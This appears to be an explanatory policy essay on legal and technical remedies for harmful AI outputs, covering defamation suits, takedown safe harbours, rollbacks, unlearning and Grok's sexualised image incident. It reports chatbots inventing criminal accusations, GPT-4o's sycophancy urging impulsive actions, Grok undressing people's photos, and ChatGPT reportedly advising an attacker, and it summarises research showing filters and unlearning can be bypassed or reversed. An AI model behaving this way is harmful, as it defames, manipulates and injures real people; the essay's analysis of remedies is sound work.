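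Robby Starbuck's case against Google matters more for a takedown rule because Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google had repeated warnings. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 that Google's chatbot was spreading lies about him, then wrote to the company's legal department in July and August 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 later answers, including invented accusations of rape and an invented assault conviction.

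On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams held that the warnings could help to prove this. In *Walters*, by contrast, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false. When Starbuck sued, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had similarly suggested that continuing to publish after gaining actual knowledge might be enough.

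The ruling decides only that Starbuck's claim is possible. The judge had not seen the letters to the legal department and assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might have identified the same 22 statements. Starbuck's estimate that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods comes from Google's AI, which he says constantly lies. Google did not raise section 230 in its motion, and it accepted for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory.

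Courts also disagree about warnings to users. The Georgia court gave OpenAI's disclaimers considerable weight. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of who had seen them. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, and observed that the feature would be much less useful if people generally considered it unreliable. The Munich view seems better for a product whose purpose is to answer questions, although a prominent warning should still carry some weight when the reader has heeded it.

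### Correction under European data protection law

In the EU, Calloway could also complain to a data protection authority, because people have a right to have mistakes in their personal data corrected. The privacy group noyb has brought such complaints against OpenAI. One, filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. Another, filed in Norway in 2025, concerned a man who ChatGPT had said was convicted of murdering two of his children.

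A right to correction works well for a database, where an official can find and change the wrong entry. A language model may have no entry for Calloway's criminal record, only a tendency to generate a claim that she was convicted when someone asks about her. If a regulator accepts blocking answers about her as a correction, Calloway may have to choose between a false answer and no answer. If the regulator requires a true answer every time, the developer may be unable to prove that it has complied.

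### Filtering after notice

Henderson and colleagues think "take down" for a generative model would probably look "more like output filtering with a safe harbor". The developer would receive a notice, add a filter, and have legal protection as long as it met the law's conditions. They also suggest reserving safe harbours for developers that use strong technical safeguards.

The practical case for this is that a filter works at a point the developer controls and can protect every user of a hosted service within hours, without the expense of retraining the model. Lee and colleagues expect courts to gradually adopt a similar approach even without a new law, because two decades of section 512 have shaped what judges and companies regard as responsible behaviour.

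Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that users can evade filters that look for exact matches. They got a model to reproduce text from *Harry Potter* with a simple instruction that would have defeated such a filter. The legal difficulty is deciding how well a filter must work for the developer to keep its protection. If having a filter is enough, Calloway may lose her right to sue in exchange for a useless one. But no developer could qualify for the safe harbour if its filter had to stop every repetition.

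Abuse would also be harder to detect than on a forum. A person with a fraud conviction could send a false notice, and the developer would have as little reason to resist as a forum does. But a blocked answer has no author outside the company who could object, and users may not know that anything is missing. A fair scheme would therefore require complainants to provide evidence and developers to tell users when they have withheld something.

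### A harbour with duties for each actor

A new "AI harbour" could set different conditions for protecting each company in the supply chain. The developer would investigate the model and correct it where possible. An app maker would correct the documents its product gives the model, and a forum would delete copies of the false answer. A user who knowingly published a falsehood would have no protection.

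This reflects how the systems work. Lee and colleagues trace generative AI through eight stages, from the original creative works to the adjustment of the finished model, and show that different companies make legally important choices at each. If Calloway's false conviction came from a faulty document in an app maker's database, retraining the underlying model would waste money, and a single duty on the developer would not address the cause.

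But every company could meet the safe harbour's conditions while Calloway remained uncompensated. She would also have to work out which company to notify, even though only the companies know which component failed. One answer is to let her send a single notice to whichever company showed her the output, and require that company to pass it on.

Open-weight models are a further problem, because the developer cannot add a filter to other people's copies. Lee and colleagues describe two ways copyright courts could respond. They could allow developers to release such models because the models have many lawful uses, which would leave some victims with nobody to notify. Or they could hold that a developer who chose to release a model it cannot control has no excuse, which could make it very risky to release open models trained on unlicensed material.

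### A duty of care that begins with notice

Under a duty of care, a developer that received a notice would have to take reasonable steps, and the victim could sue if it didn't. The harm would determine which steps were reasonable. A wrong date of birth might justify a quick correction if one is available. A false accusation of rape might justify an immediate block on the topic, tests with differently worded questions and a search of the logs for people who received the accusation.

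This is more flexible than a safe harbour because it doesn't assume that one technical measure works for every complaint. A developer would not automatically be liable if it tried hard and failed, nor would it be guaranteed protection for installing a perfunctory filter.

The main objection is that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" means. Walters lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Eric Goldman's blog points out that, if courts rely on industry standards, OpenAI largely sets its own, and smaller developers may struggle to meet them. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing minimum steps, such as replying within a few days and keeping a record of the tests the developer ran.

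A duty that begins only when the developer is notified would also not have helped the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin, because that patient was in hospital before anyone could have complained. For physical injuries, the developer's duties need to apply before the first complaint.

### Liability only after an ignored notice

The last substitute applies only to defamation. A developer would owe nothing for a false statement about a person until it had received a notice and failed to act. This rule is simple, and it doesn't require developers to check billions of answers about millions of people, which none of them could do. It also gives the victim a cheap first step, which may be all that someone like Calloway wants.

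However, the worst harm can occur before the developer receives any notice. Wolf River says it learned of the false answers from customers who had already cancelled, so a notice could not have saved those contracts. People who lose a job offer because of a private answer may never discover the reason. A rule that exempted developers from liability for harm before the first notice would leave these victims without compensation and weaken developers' incentive to prevent such errors.

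It may also be hard to say when a developer has ignored a notice. According to Starbuck's complaint, a Google employee replied to his first public post on the same day and corresponded with him for weeks, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. The false statements allegedly continued despite these replies. The legal test should therefore be what the developer did about the claim, not whether it replied.

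The better rule would treat an inadequate response to a credible notice as strong evidence of fault, but still let victims prove fault in other ways. Calloway could then rely on her notice if the chatbot kept repeating the conviction, and Wolf River could still try to show that Google had been careless before anyone complained.

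## What can and cannot be undone after a harmful output

When Ruth Calloway asks the developer to "remove" the false fraud conviction, she wants the answer her employer has already read to disappear, and she wants the chatbot to stop giving it to other people. The developer probably can't erase the answer her employer read, because it has left the developer's servers, but there are several ways to try to stop the chatbot from repeating it.

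### Where the output is now

What anyone can still do about an existing output depends mostly on where it has gone:

- It is on the developer's servers. A user has published the answer about Calloway as a shared page on the developer's website, and the developer can delete the page in minutes.
- Someone has copied it. A pupil has saved a fake nude image of a classmate and sent it to a group chat. The developer can delete the original, but only the people and services that hold the copies can delete those.
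- Someone has learned from it. Calloway's employer now believes in the conviction. A correction may help, because the claim is false. If a chatbot has correctly explained how to make a nerve agent, there is nothing to correct.
- Someone has followed its advice. The patient has taken ibuprofen with warfarin. Doctors can treat the bleeding, and a warning on the first evening would have prevented the other six days of tablets.
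- An AI agent has acted in someone else's system. If it deleted files, the owner may have a backup. If it published private data, a backup is no help.

One output can be in several of these places at once, and it tends to spread over time. The warfarin answer was in the app maker's records, on a forum and in the patient's memory within a day or so, which is why the first hours matter.

Deleting material from a company's own servers is the easiest of these tasks, but companies can still do it badly. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, studied sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had posted on the social network X. Even after posts disappeared, their images remained available to anyone with the direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. xAI owned X, so it controlled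 both the generator and the platform, which few developers do.

### Filters and changed instructions

The quickest measures change the software around the model and leave the model as it is. A developer that already runs output filters can add a rule within hours, though a new classifier takes longer because the developer has to collect examples and test it. The model can still produce the blocked material, so anyone who gets around the filter will see it.

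*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such methods can make an unwanted output less likely but cannot guarantee that it never appears. It adds that a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. To block the accusation against Calloway, the developer would similarly have to keep her name and the accusation on file.

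A developer can also change the system prompt, the written instructions that it adds to every conversation, and the change can take effect the same day. Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise and say that they may or may not work. They suit a fault that affects the model's whole manner, such as flattery, but suit Calloway's problem poorly, since a developer with millions of complaints could not mention every complainant in every conversation.

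### Return to an earlier version: GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected GPT-4o by first changing its instructions and then restoring an earlier version. An update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

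OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and had finished by Friday. It watched the early signs over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

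The correction was complete about five days after the rollout began. OpenAI took about three days to establish that there was a problem, then took the first step to correct it within hours.

A major advantage of a rollback is that the developer doesn't need to understand the fault. OpenAI suspected that several changes had together caused the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Restoring the old version undid all of the changes, including any that were real improvements.

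But a rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. Every version of a model might be wrong about warfarin, for example. The restored GPT-4o was still somewhat sycophantic, so OpenAI also planned to change its training methods and add more guardrails.

The conversations from those few days remained, along with whatever people had done because of them. A better model on Tuesday did not help anyone who had resigned from a job on Saturday with the earlier model's enthusiastic support. OpenAI's longer account gives no estimate of how many people acted on such advice and mentions no attempt to contact them.

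### Further training

Further training changes the model itself. The developer gives it examples of good answers, or rates its answers and adjusts it to make highly rated ones more likely. This can correct a general weakness, such as carelessness about drug combinations, even when a request is worded in a way that nobody thought to put in a filter.

Retraining a model is slower than adding a filter or rolling back to an earlier version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, and each required new training and testing. A developer could move faster but would risk introducing a new fault.

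The sycophantic update was itself further training, and it had passed its tests. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to launch the update. It later called that decision wrong. Further training also does not change outputs the model has already produced, and the developer can only estimate how often the old fault will return.

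### Unlearning

Unlearning, which sounds like the exact remedy Calloway needs, covers two aims that Bogen and colleagues separate. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model, while suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs.

A model does not store each training document as a separate entry that can be deleted, so the surest way to remove a document's influence is to take it out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is often too expensive for a large model, and no developer could do it for every complaint. Some methods reduce the retraining needed, but only if the developer prepared for them when it first trained the model.

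Even complete retraining may not stop the output. A model retrained without any document that contains a certain phone number might still generate the number from what it learned about phone numbers in general. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw the character because he appeared in people's personal photographs.

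Retraining might remove all information about a particular patient from a model, but a user can put some of it back. If the user supplies the patient's age and address, the model may infer an illness from what it learned about similar people. If the model invented Calloway's conviction, no document in the training data contains it, so there may be nothing to remove.

Most methods that developers call unlearning suppress a model's knowledge without removing it, and researchers usually judge them by questioning the altered model. One common test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber risks. A low score shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but the knowledge may still be in its parameters.

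Two experiments from late 2024 found that models often retain much of the information that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten, as an attacker with access to those facts might. They then tested it on other forgotten facts that no one could have guessed from the first set. The model regained 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning.

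In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues recovered knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, without training the models further. They did this by storing each parameter in four bits, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before this compression and 83% after it.

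Newer methods may hold up better than these did. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot cannot retrain or compress the model, so suppression may be good enough there for many purposes. It is much less reassuring when outsiders have the model's parameters. Unlearning one set of facts may also change the model's answers about apparently unrelated ones. Bogen and colleagues still see limited uses for unlearning, but doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance.

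The law also limits what a correction can undo. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not cancel a copyright infringement that took place during training. They compare the developer to a thief who may be punished less for returning stolen goods but has still committed theft. Their argument assumes that unlicensed training is an infringement, which is disputed, and Bogen and colleagues note that fair use may protect some of it. It is harder to dispute that a developer who had already broken the law remains responsible for that, even if a correction reduces future damage.

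### Suspending users or withdrawing the model

A developer can suspend an account within minutes, but the user keeps any saved files and may open another account, and everyone else can still get the same output. Suspension makes sense when a user deliberately creates abusive images, but not in the warfarin case, where the user only asked a question.

Suspending accounts also does little when very many people misuse a tool at once. In early January 2026, X said that it permanently suspended accounts over illegal material, TechSpot reported, but Grok's image output fell substantially only after X restricted the tool. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children. A lawsuit may deter others, but it is far too slow to stop images from spreading.

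Withdrawing a hosted model immediately stops all of its new outputs, including the useful ones. The pharmacy's chatbot and every other product built on the model would stop working unless the developer had a replacement ready. Governments can also block access to a model within their own countries. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and lifted the blocks after X announced new limits, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

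Withdrawing a single feature is often enough. xAI had that option because the trouble with Grok came from an image-editing feature that was only days old.

### The limits on Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted some 4.4 million images over the following nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

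The CCDH's estimate was higher, at about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The CCDH used a broader definition and did not check whether each image showed a real person, so the figure is not a count of victims.

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that xAI had found "lapses in safeguards" and was "urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The first substantial limit came on 8 January, when X restricted image generation to paying users. Nolan (2026) reported Grok's announcement of the change the next day. The restriction reduced the number of images, but paying users could still generate the same kinds of images as before.

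On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said it would stop users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal, Connor reported. The more effective limit came two weeks after the surge began. At the rate Conger and colleagues estimated, each day of delay before the first restriction added 200,000 sexualised images of women.

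Under the new limits, Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Nine Reuters reporters tested what Grok would still do, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok sexualised the picture in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), often after the reporter had said that the person was vulnerable or did not consent. In late January it did so in 29 of 43 attempts (67%). With so few attempts, the drop could be chance, and Reuters could not establish whether xAI had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so developers evidently can make models that refuse them.

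Many of the existing images also stayed online. The research group AI Forensics had collected 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December, and it found most of the content still on X after Grok had acknowledged the abuse. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on 15 January, and nobody can count the copies of Grok's images that people had saved by then.

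Canada's privacy commissioner later found that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said that by the June report, the companies had added safeguards and begun searching their platforms for the images. The commissioner welcomed these steps but wanted proof that they worked, and the companies agreed to report regularly to the office on how well the safeguards worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* describes the violation as ongoing at that point.

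Britain's investigation of X was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued over the images. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also describes a suit by three teenagers in Tennessee. Abusers had turned one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photographs into sexual images and circulated them online, and no change to Grok can retrieve them.

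### Finding the copies

Digital fingerprints, or hashes, can help find copies that the developer does not hold. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. PDQ, a perceptual hashing algorithm that Meta released, reduces an image to 256 ones and zeros and normally treats two images as the same if at most 31 digits differ.

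An adult who fears that an intimate image will spread can use StopNCII, a service run by a British charity. The person calculates the image's fingerprint on their own device, and the service sends the fingerprint, but not the image, to participating platforms, which can then find and block matching uploads. The American child protection centre NCMEC offers a similar service for images of people under 18.

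Fingerprint matching is probably the best available tool for an intimate image that has already spread, but it has large gaps. It does nothing on sites that don't participate, and a platform's servers cannot check images in encrypted chats. Heavy cropping may defeat it, and a second fake in another pose has a different fingerprint. The victim also needs a copy of the image to create the fingerprint. A developer would not need the victim's copy, because it could calculate a fingerprint for every image when its model generates it.

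Regulators increasingly expect platforms to stop such images from spreading as well as to delete them on request. In September 2026, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

Provenance marks show where a file came from. One kind is a signed record attached to the file, such as Content Credentials, which can name the tool that made a picture. A screenshot loses this record, and some platforms strip it. Another kind is an invisible watermark in the image itself, such as Google's SynthID. It can survive moderate cropping and compression, although a determined person may be able to damage it. Text watermarks are more fragile because rewriting the sentences weakens them.

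A mark can stop a fake photograph of an explosion from causing a panic, and investigators can use it to identify which developer's logs to search. It would have done little for the women on X. Grok's own account had posted those pictures, so everyone could see that Grok had made them, but they were still humiliating.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Almost every measure that acts on a model works only if the developer is running it, so these measures do not work on private copies of an open-weight model. The developer cannot suspend users it does not know about, and anyone running the model privately can leave out the filter and change the system prompt. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works, even offline, and people who want the harmful output have good reason to keep using it.

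Deleting a model's official download does not help much. Researchers at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse material in the dataset behind models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and urged platforms to stop distributing these models where feasible. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, but other users soon put the same files back on the site under another name.

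A partial recall is still possible. Hosting sites can delete the copies they know about, and cloud companies that run the model for customers can switch to a corrected version. This protects people who use the model through a responsible business, such as the pharmacy's customers, but does not affect private copies.

The developer's best opportunity to prevent harms that cannot be undone comes before release. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, removed documents about biological threats from the training data before training several models. These models resisted learning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of relevant material, far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

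## What a developer should have to do when an output cannot be removed

A takedown is meant to stop ongoing harm. While a stolen photograph stays on a website, more people see it, and deleting the file stops that. An AI output that nobody can delete may also be causing ongoing harm. Ruth Calloway's employer may be deciding whether to dismiss her, and other pharmacy customers who received the same answer about ibuprofen may still be taking the tablets. The developer could help all of them without deleting the output.

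A developer that cannot remove an output could still stop the model from repeating it, preserve the evidence, find the people the output reached or harmed, warn those who can still protect themselves, help others remove copies, and repair the damage or pay for it. Existing AI laws mostly concern the model and contain little about the people it has already affected.

### What the law already requires

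The EU requires developers to report "possible corrective measures" along with a serious incident, but this duty does not itself require them to take those measures, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows. Another clause requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, but one false story about a teacher is far too small to count as a systemic risk. The Code of Practice goes further by keeping an incident open until the developer has repaired the harm where possible, but signing the Code is voluntary.

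The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to "request" that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before it requests measures to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and ask for access to the model and its source code. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

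These powers suit a model that keeps causing harm for months, but they are too slow for the first day, when a warning would help most. A request to reduce a risk could perhaps include a warning to users, but Article 93 does not mention one.

China's Article 14 deals with correction more directly. A provider that finds illegal content must remove it, report it, and correct the model through further training or similar measures. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to retrain the model so that it would not produce the content again. The final text dropped that deadline, which was sensible because nobody can promise that retraining will work by a particular date. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must act against the user, for example by limiting or ending the service, and keep the relevant records.

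Article 14 therefore requires the provider to stop the output from recurring and to preserve some evidence. Wei and Heim add that the Chinese rules require a channel through which users can report problems. But Article 14 does not require the provider to tell Calloway that its chatbot has accused her of fraud, or to tell anyone who read the accusation that it is false.

The fullest early proposal for responding after release has a similar limit. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew on cybersecurity to describe what a developer could do if a released model proved dangerous. It could restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They recommended that developers keep control over access, set up teams to plan for such corrections, and agree with business customers in advance that the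 developer may make them. A pharmacy chain that has built its customer service on a model will object if the model is suddenly shut down, and without such an agreement the developer may hesitate for fear of breaching its contract.

Developers have since used several of these measures, as when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o and xAI restricted Grok's image tool. But Sidhu and colleagues, who build on the 2023 paper, found in 2026 that the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting was still a significant gap, and they propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template to fill it. The 2023 proposals also depend on the developer controlling access, so they do not work for open-weight models, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged. And all the corrections act on the model or on access to it, so they protect only future users.

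### Stopping repetition

The duty to stop the model from repeating the output should apply most widely, because it protects people the output has not yet reached and often only the developer can do it. If the chatbot keeps telling patients that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, warning past customers will not protect new ones.

The main objection is that a developer in a hurry will block too much. It could stop the warfarin error within an hour by refusing every question about medicines, but some people would then miss a correct warning about another dangerous combination. A broad block is reasonable as a first step if the possible harm is severe, but for a wrong date of birth it would do more harm than the error. A developer that uses a broad block should have to review it within days and replace it with a narrower one.

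A developer should have to act once it has credible evidence of a fault that could recur in a model it controls. The worse a recurrence would be, the more the developer should have to do. The law should require reasonable measures and a record of tests, not a guarantee that the fault will never recur. It can fairly require more when competitors have already solved the problem, as they had with sexualised edits of photographs.

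### Preserving evidence before changing anything

Correcting a model can destroy evidence, because once the developer has retrained it and changed its filters, nobody may be able to reproduce the failure. An investigator needs the conversations, the version of the model that failed, its instructions and filter settings and, for an AI agent, its permissions. Sidhu and colleagues would add records of the developer's decisions, such as who approved a change to the model and which risks the developer knowingly accepted. These records can show that a failure began with a management decision.

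Saving most of this takes little time and need not delay the correction. Privacy is a harder objection. The records may include a patient's medical questions or a sexualised picture of a child's face, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers have sometimes identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Preserved conversations can also become public. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who had committed a mass shooting in Canada, although OpenAI had argued to keep them sealed.

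A proposed Canadian law offers a useful model for limiting this risk. Under the bill, published by the Parliament of Canada, a social media company that blocks terrorist content or incitement to violence would have to keep the material and related data for one year. It would then have to destroy anything it would not otherwise have kept, unless a court order or police demand requires it to keep the material. The rule does not cover chatbots, but it would suit them. A developer should have to preserve records once it suspects a serious incident, keep them where few staff can open them, and destroy them on a fixed date unless they are still needed for an investigation or lawsuit. It should not have to store every conversation in case one becomes evidence.

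### Finding the people affected

The developer can search its logs for everyone who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen together and see who received the wrong answer. The developer may know these users only by their account numbers in the pharmacy's app. It would then have to send the numbers to the app maker, which could match them to names with the pharmacy's help. Contracts should settle in advance who does this, because lawyers will not agree on it quickly after an incident.

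Logs show who received an answer but not who was harmed by it. Reports from outside the company can supply some of that information. Wei and Heim describe how the United States tracks harm from pesticides, which also pass through many hands before they hurt someone. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies contribute information. If poison control centres asked callers whether a chatbot had advised them, they would find some warfarin cases that no developer could find alone.

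Searching for the people affected can invade privacy. Finding the patients means examining conversations about health, and identifying strangers in sexualised pictures could mean running their faces through a recognition system, which many of them would find nearly as objectionable as the pictures. The duty to search should so apply only if the harm is serious and the search could help someone avoid or repair it. The developer should search its own records for the particular failure, use software for most of the reading, and match faces only for people who ask.

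### Warning those who can still act

Some victims will learn of a danger only if the developer tells them, as happened after the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Yet the incident reporting rules in the EU and California require developers to notify the authorities but not the person harmed. Arnold and Llerena list questions that an incident law should answer, including how quickly OpenAI alerted affected parties and whether any of the harm is still going on.

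Three older areas of law already require companies to warn people.

Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that suffers a data breach must tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. It doesn't have to if the data was unreadable, for instance because it was encrypted, or if later steps have removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The high-risk threshold and the option of a public announcement would both work for AI incidents. But a company that loses a customer database generally knows whose details were in it, whereas a developer may not know whom its model has made a false claim about until that person complains. A careless warning could also spread the claim. In such cases, the developer should send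 a correction to the people who received the false claim and should not announce it more widely.

**Product recalls.** The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to contact directly the affected consumers they can identify, and normally to offer them a choice of remedies, such as a repair or a refund. Recalls often fail because people ignore the letter and keep the product. The developer of a hosted model has an easier task, since it can correct the model for every user at once without their help. However, a recall prevents future harm by removing the product, while correcting a model does not withdraw answers it has already given, so the patient may keep taking ibuprofen. The developer of an open-weight model has a harder task than a manufacturer, because some users want to keep the defect and the developer has no list of who has a copy.

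**Warnings after sale.** The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary that not every US state follows, would require a seller to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would. It names four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
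- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The warfarin case meets all four once the developer has found the answers in its logs. A correct recipe for a nerve agent does not, because the person who received it may be the source of the danger, so any warning has to go to someone else. The comparison is weaker when the victim is a bystander who never used the product. Courts have also not yet settled whether a chatbot's answer is a product.

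These four conditions are a good basis for a duty to warn about serious AI harms. They also answer the objection that people will ignore warnings if they receive too many, because developers would not have to warn anyone about trivial errors or errors the recipient can no longer do anything about. The developer should explain what went wrong and what to do now. "We have identified an issue affecting some health responses" is useless to someone who needs to be told "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, and call your doctor if you already have".

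The deadline for warning someone should depend on how long that person has left to act. A developer that signed the Code of Practice has 15 days to tell the AI Office about a serious injury. If it waited that long to tell the other customers, many would have finished their tablets. Public authorities can help when the developer cannot reach everyone. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, which matters when a report filed in Brussels concerns a danger to people in Ohio.

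### Helping others remove copies

A developer cannot delete a picture from someone else's website, but it can make deletion much easier by sending the picture's digital fingerprint to platforms before the victim has found any copies. It can also give the victim a signed statement that its tool generated the picture, which would help if an employer doubts that the picture is fake or a moderator is slow to remove it.

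Platforms increasingly have to act on such information. Canada's bill would give social media companies 24 hours to block an intimate image shared without consent, starting when a user flags it or the company identifies it. The company could identify it through a fingerprint match. The bill exempts private messages, so it would not cover the school group chat.

Developers could send platforms huge lists of anything that might embarrass them, and platforms could delete lawful material without checking it. A developer should therefore have to help only with specific items that are unlawful or plainly harmful, such as fake intimate images. It should not send out fingerprints of every false sentence, because a sentence's fingerprint also matches a newspaper article that quotes the sentence to correct it. Where possible, the victim should decide whether to involve platforms, because some victims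 would prefer that fewer strangers handle the picture, even in coded form.

### Repair and compensation

Only repair or compensation deals with harm that has already happened. Even if every step described so far worked perfectly, the patient who bled would still have a hospital bill. Requiring developers to repair or compensate for harm also gives them a reason to prevent the next incident, since prevention may be cheaper.

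A rule that made developers pay for every harmful output would go too far. A model that answers billions of questions will sometimes be wrong even if its developer has been careful, and the same model may have prevented other injuries. The user may also be mainly to blame, as when someone makes a fake picture to humiliate a former partner. If the developer always pays, that person pays nothing, and smaller developers may stop offering useful services.

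A developer should have to offer practical help once its records show that its model contributed to serious harm, without thereby admitting legal fault. This help could include restoring files that an agent deleted, correcting a false statement with the people who received it, or paying for a service that searches for copies of a fake image. It usually costs much less than a lawsuit, and delay makes it less effective. Full damages should generally depend on fault, including a failure to act on a credible notice. This is hard on victims who would get practical help but no money, but the alternative is to make developers liable for any harm their models' outputs cause, even when the developers are not at fault.

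### Should a developer warn the police about a user?

A developer sometimes learns of a danger from what a user tells the model, before anyone is hurt. Warning the police could save lives, but it would also give private conversations to people who can arrest the user. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025.

OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity, and staff reviewed the conversations. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account but had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

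On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account since the ban. Much like a takedown, the ban had removed her from one account without reducing the danger she posed.

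The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The magazine Mother Jones reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the attacker had made and advised her on how to improve it. The judge ordered OpenAI's logs released on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. If Mother Jones's report is right, OpenAI also failed to stop its model from helping her, so it would have had duties beyond calling the police.

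Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the attack and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices, The Logic reported. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. It said it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In March the AI minister asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged over the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

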